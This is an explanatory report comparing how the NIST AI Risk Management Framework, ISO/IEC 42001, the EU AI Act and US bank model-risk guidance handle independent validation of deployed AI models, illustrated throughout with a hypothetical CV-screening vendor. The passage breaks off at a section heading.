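# Independent validation of deployed AI models under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

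## What independent validation means and which rules ask for it

Independent validation of an AI model means that people who did not build the model check whether it does what its maker claims. US bank regulators have expected something like it for financial models since 2011. For AI in general, three texts guide organisations: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework from the US government; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which a company can be certified; and the EU AI Act, a European Union regulation. They differ on who should check a model and what the checker needs to see.

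A company might, for example, sell software for screening job applications. A hospital group uploads a few hundred CVs for a nursing post and gets back a ranked list. The software reads the CVs with a general-purpose language model that the company rents from a large AI developer. The company adds its own instructions, a scoring formula and an interface for the recruiter. It promises in its brochure that the ranking picks out suitable candidates and does not disadvantage older ones. The developer says that it has removed from the model the personal data of people who asked for deletion.

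Who must check these claims, when, and with what access? The developer has the training data and the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The vendor knows its own instructions and formula, but it can only send text to the model and read the replies. Only the hospital finds out how the nurses it hired do at work, and it doesn't learn how the people the software ranked last would have done. A test before the sale covers only the version on sale at the time, and the developer may later update the model or the hospital may start using the software to hire accountants.

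### What the checker examines

Verification means checking that software meets its specification. Suppose the vendor's engineers specified that the software deletes names before scoring and gives every application a score from 0 to 100. A colleague can verify both fairly quickly. Validation means checking that the software serves its purpose, in this case that the people with high scores make good nurses in this hospital. Software that meets its specification can still fail validation, for instance if the formula happens to reward long CVs.

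Evaluation is a looser word for measuring what a system can do and what harm it might cause. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University noted that both developers and independent third parties rely on it, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). The US standards agency NIST groups testing, evaluation, validation and verification under the abbreviation TEVV.

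An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a finding, and setting the criteria is often the hard part. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists questions for AI auditors. The first is whether the system is fit for its purpose and whether its processes, controls and performance are as claimed. An audit that only tests claims can be limited to that question. Others concern the quality of the data, monitoring in use, and review by someone with real authority who took no direct part in development or operation. One commenter told the agency that auditors who could be liable for false assurance should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. A question such as "Does the ranking disadvantage older applicants?" can be answered yes or no only after someone sets an age, a measure of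 disadvantage and a threshold.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take up a distinction between process audits, which cover a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which cover a system's properties and capabilities. For a tool that scores CVs, a process auditor would ask who at the vendor signs off a new version and what happens to complaints. A technology auditor would submit pairs of CVs that differ only in date of birth and compare the scores.

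How far good procedures lead to good software is an open empirical question. Kim and colleagues propose examining procedures and software together, which they call assurance, and they tried their method on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency. They treat it as a widely accepted premise that better procedures cause better outcomes, and did not try to prove it. They say a rigorous test would need long-running studies across many fields. Anyone who uses a certificate for procedures as evidence about a product relies on the same premise.

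### Who checks, and what they can see

In product testing, a check is first-party if the maker performs it, second-party if the customer or someone acting for the customer does, and third-party if whoever performs it has no interest in making or buying the product.

These labels measure independence poorly. A vendor's employee who reports to a separate manager and can stop a release is still a first party, but may be freer to report a fault than a consultant who hopes for next year's contract. Definitions also vary. Kim and colleagues define third parties as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include an employee from another department of the same company.

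The NTIA wanted both self-assessment and independent evaluation. Internal evaluators have access to the relevant material, and in 2024 their methods were more mature than those of outsiders. But people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving, and the agency concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. Publishing internal assessments is not a simple remedy, as several industry commenters warned that firms would search less thoroughly for faults if they had to disclose what they found. Outside evaluators may have less reason to be lenient, but Kim and colleagues point out that they may lack critical data.

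How much a checker can find depends heavily on their access. With documentary access, the checker reads design records, test reports and complaint logs, and often interviews staff. With black-box access, the checker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the checker examine the model's weights and internal workings.

Getting more of one kind of access does not give an evaluator more of another. A certifier may read every policy the vendor has without running the software, while a researcher with a trial account could submit a thousand invented CVs and see none of the vendor's documents. In embedded evaluation, outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period, so they can compare the documents with how the models behave. The vendor in the example has less access than that to the central component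 of its own product, which it can test only as a black box.

### Three instruments

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023, as Congress had directed in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and it groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A revision is in progress, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's standard for independence is modest, since in-house experts qualify if they were not front-line developers of the system. The CV-screening vendor could meet it with an engineer from another team, and NIST would not penalise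 the vendor for doing nothing.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI work, and it is suitable for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Adoption is voluntary, but a customer can make it a commercial necessity. The hospital group, for example, might accept bids only from certified vendors. A company that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body, whose auditors must be independent in the sense of being impartial towards the company they examine. The certificate covers the vendor's procedures, not how the software ranks nurses.

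The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start to apply in stages. It mainly applies to providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they sell there.

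Software that screens job applicants is a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act, so it is subject to the Act's fullest set of product rules. Before selling it, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements. Vendors of hiring software do this assessment themselves, but some other high-risk products need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The independent check on hiring software comes from the market surveillance authority, a public body that can inspect products in use and order their correction or withdrawal. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which include model evaluation if the model's capability or reach makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

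"Independent" can mean a colleague from another team, a certifier who is impartial towards its client, or a public inspector who may check the system after it is sold. None of the three instruments simply mandates outside audits. Kim and colleagues class the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to a mandate for outside audits. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year.

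### "Effective challenge" in banking

US bank supervisors established the idea of a separate checker well before any of these texts. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covers the models that banks use to approve loans, value securities and measure risk. The regulators saw two ways for a model to do damage: it could contain an error, or someone could use a sound model for the wrong job.

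The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", a critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from model development and their pay does not reward quick approval. Challengers also need the competence to find faults and enough influence to make others act on their findings.

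The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that validators should generally be people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the verdict. They treated independence as a means of getting the incentives right, "not an end in itself". Developers could still do part of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically and ran further checks. Supervisors were to judge the arrangement by its results, such as the problems validators raised and the changes management made. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use or tightly restrict its use until they were fixed.

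Validation in this sense had three elements, and all three could in principle apply to the CV-screening software. A review of conceptual soundness would examine whether there is reason to expect the scoring formula to predict good nursing. Ongoing monitoring would check for changes in the applicants, the posts or the software. Outcomes analysis would compare scores with later job performance, although the hospital has no performance records for applicants it rejected. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, including models bought from vendors.

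The regulators were wary of leaving validation to users, who seldom challenge a result that favours them. For example, a recruiter who gets a shortlist in a minute may have little reason to question it.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same date, rescinded the OCC's own version. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third main US bank regulator, joined them in issuing the new text.

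The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge in a looser form. Challengers need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing to bring about change. The guidance drops the yearly review and the old general rule against validation by a model's developers and users. The quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The regulators expect the guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management.

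In the revision, the regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology from a bank, but they still treat validation of the product as important, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it. They exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank screened CVs from its own job applicants with software that runs on a generative model, the guidance would not cover that software.

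The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It covers "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". Consequences matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and banks may adapt the degree of independence to the use. US bank regulators have kept the principle that a separate person should challenge the model, but they now give banks much more room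 to decide how separate that person must be.

### Four answers and four disputed questions

The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the practice that has developed for the most capable models together include four approaches to who should check a deployed model.

| Who checks | What they examine | Main source of the answer | In the CV-screening case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staff inside the organisation | The model and its performance | Bank guidance and the NIST framework | An engineer from another team tests the ranking |
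| A certifier of the organisation's procedures | The management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside auditor examines the vendor's policies and records |
| The provider itself, under public inspection | The product, against legal requirements | EU rules for high-risk systems | The vendor assesses its software, and an authority may inspect it later |
| Outside evaluators of the model | The model's behaviour, sometimes its internals | EU duties for the most capable models and US companies' commitments | Evaluators test the general-purpose model that the vendor rents |

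A company can combine these, and a large one may have to. Which of them deserves most trust turns on four questions.

- Do tests before release show how a model behaves in use? If they do not, the vendor's assessment before sale is a weak guide to what happens at the hospital, and more depends on monitoring.
- Can an auditor judge a model by its outputs alone? Outsiders often get no more than that, so a negative answer would favour inside staff, or evaluators with much deeper access.
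- Can anyone verify that a developer has removed data from a model? The vendor repeats the developer's claim to its customers without any means of looking at the weights.
- Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor? A certification body earns its fee from the company it examines, and the vendor's own engineer draws a salary from it.

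## Separate checkers inside the organisation: the NIST framework

An organisation that follows the NIST framework appoints its own checkers, decides how much risk to accept and keeps the results. NIST does not inspect anyone. Most of the framework's content on independence is in one line of one table, which is easier to understand in the context of the full document.

### Functions, categories and subcategories

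NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, consists largely of tables that divide four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, with labels such as MEASURE 1.3. Each subcategory describes a result that an organisation should achieve, and NIST lets the organisation choose the method.

Govern covers policies, roles and training, and it runs through the other three functions. Under Map, an organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, the organisation acts on the results. It can reduce a risk, accept it, pass it to someone else or avoid it, if necessary by switching the system off.

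NIST does not intend any of this as a checklist. Users may choose some subcategories and leave others, so no organisation can pass or fail the framework as a whole.

Two companion documents, also voluntary, add detail. The Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), published in 2024, suggests further actions for systems that generate text, images or other content, such as the language model inside the CV-screening software.

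### Who may check: MEASURE 1.3

MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", "and/or independent assessors". A company can therefore use its own staff, outsiders or both. These people have to be involved, but they need not lead the assessment or have any say over a release. The subcategory does not define "front-line". NIST adds that organisations should consult domain experts, users, people outside the development team and affected communities, but only as far as the organisation's own risk tolerance makes this necessary.

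NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) also contains a stricter version of MEASURE 1.3, which excludes only the front-line developers. A note to a diagram of AI roles describes it as best practice to separate the people who build and use models from those who verify and validate them. This is close to the bank regulators' 2011 rule, which also generally kept users out of validation.

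In the Playbook's chapter on the Govern function, NIST suggests putting development and testing under separate management. In some organisations testers report through a risk department or directly to executives, which makes it harder for a project team to bypass them. NIST thinks this may also counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon work that has already cost a lot. In the *Measure* chapter, it suggests that organisations assess the "independence and stature" of their testers and examine whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find problems. The chapter lists SR 11-7 among its references, and its concern with incentives and standing is much like SR 11-7's "effective challenge".

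Suppose the CV-screening vendor has forty employees, five of whom built the scoring formula and wrote the instructions for the language model.

| Arrangement at the vendor | Does it satisfy MEASURE 1.3? |
|---|---|
| One of the five retests the ranking before every release | No, because she is a front-line developer |
| An engineer from the vendor's payroll product tests the ranking every quarter and after each model update | Yes |
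| The same engineer tests it once, before launch | No, because the assessment is not regular |
| A consultancy tests it every year | Yes, as an independent assessor |
| The head of engineering, who approved the formula but wrote none of it, runs the tests | Arguable, as it depends on the meaning of "front-line" |
| The vendor relies on test results published by the language model's developer | No, because they cover one component and not the ranking |

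The payroll engineer would satisfy MEASURE 1.3 even if she reported to the manager who had promised the hospital a release date. The Playbook suggests more than that, but it is optional. Satisfying MEASURE 1.3 only means that the vendor could truthfully claim to follow it.

### What the checker has to show

Under MEASURE 2.3, an organisation measures a system's performance in conditions similar to those in which people will use it. The NIST Playbook explains that tests on stored data can only predict what might happen, because they approximate the expected use. It suggests testing in conditions that do not favour the system and recording how they differ from the real setting. The payroll engineer would therefore test the system on realistic nursing applications, including badly scanned ones, and watch recruiters use the ranking under time pressure. She would have to look for good candidates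 ranked too low as well as poor ones ranked too high. Since the hospital cannot know how rejected applicants would have performed, she might ask experienced ward managers to grade the same CVs without seeing the scores. She should also record that these grades are a substitute for job performance.

Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results hold beyond the conditions in which it developed the technology. Because NIST ties validation to a specific intended use, a validation for nursing posts doesn't apply to accounting posts.

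The Playbook identifies a problem that matters a great deal for hiring software. Developers often cannot measure the thing they care about, so they construct an indicator for it, and one of NIST's own examples of such a thing is "hireability". It suggests examining three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity means that the indicator measures the concept it claims to measure. If the vendor tuned its formula to match past shortlists, a high score may reflect the tastes of earlier recruiters and say little about nursing.
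- Internal validity means that other factors do not explain the result. High scorers might do well at work because the hospital placed them on better-staffed wards.
- External validity means that the result holds elsewhere, for example in a rural hospital with a different pool of applicants.

An engineer could confirm that the software runs as designed without learning anything about these three. They take more time and data than a software test and require someone who knows nursing.

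MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring the system in production. The main worry is drift, where conditions change until the design's assumptions no longer hold. For instance, applicants might start writing their CVs with AI tools, removing differences in style that once carried some information. NIST suggests comparing measurements from live use with those from pre-release tests, setting alerts for unusual changes in inputs or outputs, and checking outputs against real outcomes as these become known. The last check is partly a practical problem for a vendor, because the outcomes are in the hospital's personnel files.

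MANAGE 4.1 calls for a post-deployment plan that includes ways to collect reports from users, appeal against or override an output, respond to incidents, manage changes and retire the system. In *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, NIST suggests repeating the tests for validity, bias, privacy and security after deployment. It also suggests a fixed schedule for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

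Another suggestion under MANAGE 4.1 is to track changes to datasets, including requests to delete data. This is relevant to the model developer's claim that it has removed people's personal data. A log can show that someone deleted a record from a dataset, but not that the record has stopped influencing a model already trained on it.

The vendor has a further difficulty because it did not build the model it depends on. NIST acknowledges that pre-trained models make bad outcomes harder to anticipate, and that poor documentation makes the causes of those outcomes harder to find. It suggests that organisations monitor such models independently and continually. The vendor could keep a fixed set of CVs and have the model rank them again whenever the developer updates it. That would show whether the ranking had changed, but probably not why.

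### Outside evaluation in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's Generative AI Profile gives outsiders a larger role. It suggests that organisations use both internal and external evaluations, before deployment and on an ongoing basis, to examine a model's risky capabilities and the robustness of its safety measures. It also suggests independent evaluations of a type and robustness proportionate to the risks. Under MEASURE 1.3, it suggests verifying that people who run red-teaming and similar exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model.

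NIST labels each suggestion with the risks it addresses. The suggestion to pair internal with external evaluation is labelled for information security and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The suggestion on proportionate independent evaluation also covers harmful bias. NIST therefore suggests fairly directly that the developer of a powerful language model bring in outsiders. Its suggestion to the CV-screening vendor, whose main risk is bias, is softer, and the vendor must judge for itself what is proportionate.

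Other parts of the profile suit the vendor better. NIST warns against drawing conclusions about a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. It suggests evaluating a model again after adapting it, and reassessing the risks before using it in a new field. It also suggests a warning system for when a customer moves the software into a field where the old assumptions may not hold, as the hospital plans to do by ranking accountants with a tool for nurses.

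### The case for checking from inside

The best argument for internal checkers is that they know the system. The payroll engineer can read the scoring formula and the complaints, and ask a colleague why an instruction has an odd exception. She can run her tests the morning after an update. A consultant needs a contract, a confidentiality agreement and some weeks to understand the product, and by then the model may have changed again.

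NIST also scales the effort to the risk, reserving the most thorough process for the highest risks and accepting a lower priority for systems that are low-risk in their context. A company that uses AI to allocate parking spaces, for example, can have a colleague check the system. If every such system needed an outside audit, many firms would presumably spend their budgets on trivial ones.

Small firms can do this too. In some industries, large organisations have "three lines of defence", with separate teams for development, risk management and auditing. NIST accepts that this may be impractical for smaller organisations and offers the bank regulators' effective challenge as one alternative. But a start-up whose only three engineers all wrote the scoring formula would have to find an expert outside the firm.

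The argument from knowledge is weaker when several companies are behind a product. NIST's outline for a testing standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), points out that a model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight. NIST adds that validation requires knowing the particular organisation's requirements, so the vendor's engineer can verify the software on her own but needs the hospital's help to validate it.

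Knowledge doesn't give anyone a reason to report bad news, either. NIST says that using the framework alone will not provide the appropriate incentives, and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior management. The engineer's findings are useful only to the extent that her managers are willing to act on them.

### No pass mark

Suppose she finds that applicants over 50 reach the shortlist 15% less often than younger applicants with equivalent CVs. One vendor might withdraw the product, while another might decide the difference is tolerable and release it. Both could say they had followed the framework, because NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. Under MEASURE 1.3, the same tolerance determines how far a company needs to consult users and affected people, so a company that accepts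 more risk can also justify consulting them less.

NIST can reasonably answer that it wrote one text for every sector, at a time when experts did not agree on robust ways to measure AI risks, and that a single number for both parking spaces and nursing posts would have been arbitrary. Where laws or professional rules already set limits, NIST tells organisations to follow them, so the second vendor still has to comply with the law on age discrimination. Where there are no such rules, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST does set a floor in general terms, which is that development and deployment should stop if severe harm is occurring or imminent, or if catastrophic risks are present, until people can manage the risk.

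In the companion documents, NIST partly describes a pass mark that the company sets for itself. In the profile, NIST suggests including minimum performance thresholds in the decision to release a system. In the Playbook, it suggests defining acceptable limits and recording which risks the organisation will not measure and why. Under MANAGE 1.4, the organisation also documents the risks that remain for buyers and end users.

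If the vendor writes down before the test that a gap of more than 5% will block the release, a manager who wants to release with a 15% gap has to overrule a dated document. This constrains the manager, but only weakly if nobody outside the company ever reads the document. The framework can make a conscientious company more careful, but its effect on a careless one depends largely on whether a customer, a regulator or a court can obtain the records.

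### How a voluntary text gains force

A customer can write the framework into a contract. NIST suggests clauses that let an organisation evaluate its AI suppliers' processes and standards. It also suggests that contracts assign responsibility for incidents and for changes in a system over time, and that buyers request notice of serious incidents. The hospital group could require the vendor to follow MEASURE 1.3, name the person who does the testing and hand over the results. A missed quarterly test would then be a breach of contract. The vendor could ask for the same terms from the company that supplies its language model, though a small customer of a very large developer may not get them.

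State legislatures have made the framework part of a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 protects some companies that discover their own violations, including through an internal review if the company substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, had a similar defence for companies that found and cured a violation while following the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. It also made these texts a reference point for the risk programmes it required from companies that use high-risk systems, including hiring tools. In 2025, lawmakers postponed the Act from February to June 2026, so a company should check the text now in force before relying on that defence.

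Such a defence is awkward to apply because the framework is not meant as a checklist. NIST lets users choose among the actions, so a court would have to decide what substantial compliance means. In practice, a company's best evidence would probably be its own records of who tested the system, when, against which threshold, and what happened next. A vendor worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep the records that the framework recommends, though it may also be tempted to make them look better than they should.

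Sector bodies can make NIST's general text more specific. In February 2026 the US Treasury released an AI risk management framework for financial services with 230 control objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts it among the frameworks aligned with NIST's. An examiner or customer can check an individual control more easily than a broad outcome such as MEASURE 2.5.

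### The revision and the new testing documents

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028, but the revision is already under way. The White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion most directly affects the category GOVERN 3, which has those words in its title. MEASURE 1.3 contains none of the terms that NIST has to remove, although one of the Playbook's suggestions for it is to evaluate the demographic diversity of the internal team. NIST will update the Playbook after revising the framework. Because the Texas defence refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, a new edition could change the requirements for companies there without a vote in the legislature.

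NIST is also adding documents for particular settings. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its web page on the *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The most substantial new text on testing is NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published on 7 August 2026. It sets out a four-stage method in which an organisation starts from its own objectives and develops an assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", to suit them. The assessment puts a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the CV-screening software, the concept might be equal treatment by age, and an event might be a trial in which recruiters shortlist candidates with and without the ranking.

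The draft covers older statistical models as well as language models and AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the body that coordinates US standards, describes the method as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The method could help the payroll engineer plan better tests, but it does not supply the missing pass mark, because the organisation still chooses the objectives. NIST invited comments until 6 October 2026 from evaluators and from readers of evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

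NIST is also preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it gives to private standards bodies as proposals. It has published a first public draft on documenting models and datasets, which lists the fields that such documentation should or could include. The draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation was still an outline when NIST last described the project. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that NIST reorganised its AI consortium in May 2026 and assigned one of six task groups to work on this draft.

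In the outline, NIST does not plan to prescribe testing methods, because the field is changing too fast. It expects many results to be probabilities that hold only for a limited time, and thinks it is probably impossible to establish some characteristics of systems based on large language models with complete certainty. It hopes to settle the vocabulary, so that a vendor and a hospital mean the same thing when they write "validated" in a contract.

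NIST will submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If the subcommittee takes up the draft, NIST will have no more influence over the final text than an ordinary contributor. The result would be another voluntary standard, intended to work with the existing ISO/IEC standards on AI.

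## Certifying how an organisation manages AI: ISO/IEC 42001

The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, which may later take up NIST's draft on testing, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Under the NIST framework, the CV-screening vendor can keep a bad test result within the company. A vendor that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to open its files to an outside auditor at least once a year.

### What the standard requires

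ISO uses "management system" to mean the set of policies, objectives and processes that an organisation uses to get the results it wants. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 the environment and ISO/IEC 27001 information security. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with these standards, so a company can add AI to a management system it already runs. By design, the standard leaves out specific guidance on management processes, and it sets no level of accuracy or fairness for any product.

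The vendor would first set the scope, which is the part of its business that the management system covers. Hyperproof, a compliance-software company, advises clients that they do not have to include every department or product. The vendor could include CV screening and leave out its payroll software. "The organisation" would then mean only the part within the scope, and "top management" would mean whoever runs that part.

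Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility for the system. The company then carries out two assessments. In the AI risk assessment, it looks for events that could keep it from meeting its AI objectives, such as a model update that changes the ranking. In the AI system impact assessment, it considers the effects on individuals, groups and societies. This includes the effect on a 58-year-old nurse ranked at the bottom of the list, even if the vendor loses no customers as a result. The company repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes.

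The company must also monitor and measure its AI work, but it decides how often, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether staff follow the company's own rules and those of the standard, in practice as well as on paper. These auditors can be employees or outsiders working for the company. Top management reviews the results, and the company must correct the causes of any failures.

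NIST has published a table matching its framework to ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs MEASURE 1.3, the subcategory on separate assessors, with the internal audit programme and several other clauses. The match is loose because the payroll engineer who satisfies MEASURE 1.3 tests the ranking itself, whereas an internal auditor might only check that she tested it on time.

### The controls and the statement of applicability

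Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the consultancy RiskProfs. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a sign-off before release. Three of the 38 directly concern validation.

- A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation. The company must document its methods and specify how and when to use them, according to the summary in Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a page from a compliance-software firm.
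- A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring. Aviso Consultancy gives the minimum as system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- A.6.2.8 covers event logs, the automatic records of what a system did. The company chooses the stages at which to keep them, but it must keep them at least while the system is in use.

NIST's table pairs the guidance on verification and validation with MEASURE 2.5, under which an organisation demonstrates that a system is valid and reliable. The requirement in A.6.2.4 is slightly different: the organisation must define how it will find out whether the system is valid and reliable. The vendor could apply an excellent validation procedure and still get a terrible result. The standard also notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

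In a statement of applicability, a company lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The vendor might exclude a control on acquiring training data because it rents its language model and trains nothing. A lack of customer complaints would hardly justify excluding validation. The vendor may also add controls, such as a rule that two ward managers grade a sample of CVs before each major release.

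A hospital that sees only the certificate won't learn which controls the vendor left out or why, so it should also ask for the vendor's statement of applicability.

### From application to renewal

The general procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. One cycle takes three years.

1. The vendor agrees a scope with a certification body, which estimates how much auditor time it needs.
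2. In the first stage of the audit, the auditors review documents such as the AI policy, the two assessments and the statement of applicability. They decide whether the vendor is ready for the rest.
3. In the second stage they visit the vendor, interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe.
4. The auditors report any nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. A major one casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, and the vendor must correct it before it gets a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
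5. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system.
7. Before the three years are up, a renewal audit covers the whole system again.

If the payroll engineer missed one quarterly test, the auditors would probably record a minor nonconformity. If nobody had tested the ranking since launch, they should record a major one. After certification, a serious failure can lead the certification body to suspend or withdraw the certificate.

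### Who checks the certifier

Until July 2025, certifiers of AI management systems had only the general rules to work from. An auditor who is very good at examining complaints procedures may still not think to ask whether the vendor tested its formula on the same CVs it used to tune it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published on 7 July 2025 (IEC, 2025), adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1. Certifiers have to show that they are competent, consistent and reliable in auditing AI management systems. According to ISO (2025), AI raises unusual problems in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency, and auditors need specialised knowledge of these areas. The standards retailer iTeh also mentions guidance on audit planning, including remote audits, and clearer certification documents.

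BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, welcomed the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It reported that hundreds of UK firms offered AI assurance, that many of them also developed AI, and that qualified auditors were scarce. BSI sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in customers distrusting cheaper rivals, but a shortage of people who understand both auditing and machine learning is plausible.

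Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. They examine a certifier's procedures and its evidence of auditors' competence, and send their own assessors to watch some audits. They can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria. The standard also allows for peer assessment, in which certification bodies examine one another. An accreditation body does not repeat the audit of the vendor, so it is one step further from the software than the certifier.

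The law does not generally require a firm to be accredited before it sells certificates. The vendor could therefore buy a certificate from a firm that no accreditation body has assessed, and a customer would have to look for the accreditation mark to tell the difference.

### What the vendor's certificate would attest

Suppose the vendor released nine versions of its software last year and the auditor picks three. For each, she asks for the validation plan, the results, the tester's name and the approval. Two files are complete. In the third case, the developer of the language model issued an update on a Friday, the vendor shipped its new version on Monday, and the engineer tested it on Wednesday. The dates alone give the auditor a useful finding. She records a nonconformity because the vendor released the version before testing it, and asks why the release procedure allowed this.

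The 15% gap between younger and older applicants is harder for her to judge. If the vendor had set a limit of 5% and a manager released the version without following the procedure for exceptions, she should object, because the vendor broke its own rule. If the vendor had set the limit at 20%, the gap would be within it. She could question whether the impact assessment justified a limit that high, but the standard sets no limit of its own.

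The certificate would state, roughly, that the vendor's AI management system for developing and supplying CV-screening software conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. It would not show the hospital that high-scoring applicants make good nurses, or support the model developer's claim to have removed people's data. To assess the data claim, an auditor could examine only how the vendor chose its supplier and what assurances it collected.

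In a BSI survey of 8,911 working professionals in eight countries, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. A busy customer could mistake an organisation's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for validation of its AI tools, and could easily be disappointed.

Product certification comes closer to validating a deployed model than management-system certification does. ISO/IEC 17065 is the general standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. These bodies evaluate a particular product against published requirements, and the certification scheme can require tests of the product itself.

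| | Management-system certificate | Product certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the certifier examines | The vendor's procedures within the agreed scope | An identified version of the ranking software |
| Typical evidence | Interviews and sampled records | Test results, possibly with a review of how the vendor makes the product |
| A 15% gap by age | A nonconformity if it breaches the vendor's own criteria or procedures | A failure if the scheme sets a lower limit |
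| A new version of the software | Comes under the same procedures | May need a new evaluation |

A product scheme for hiring software would need an agreed test and a pass mark, which NIST declined to supply. Product certification and management-system certification can be combined. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from the Estonian standards body, notes that wider product schemes under ISO/IEC 17065 can incorporate ISO/IEC 42006. A certifier might then test one version thoroughly and audit the vendor's procedures for testing later ones.

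### The case for certifying the organisation

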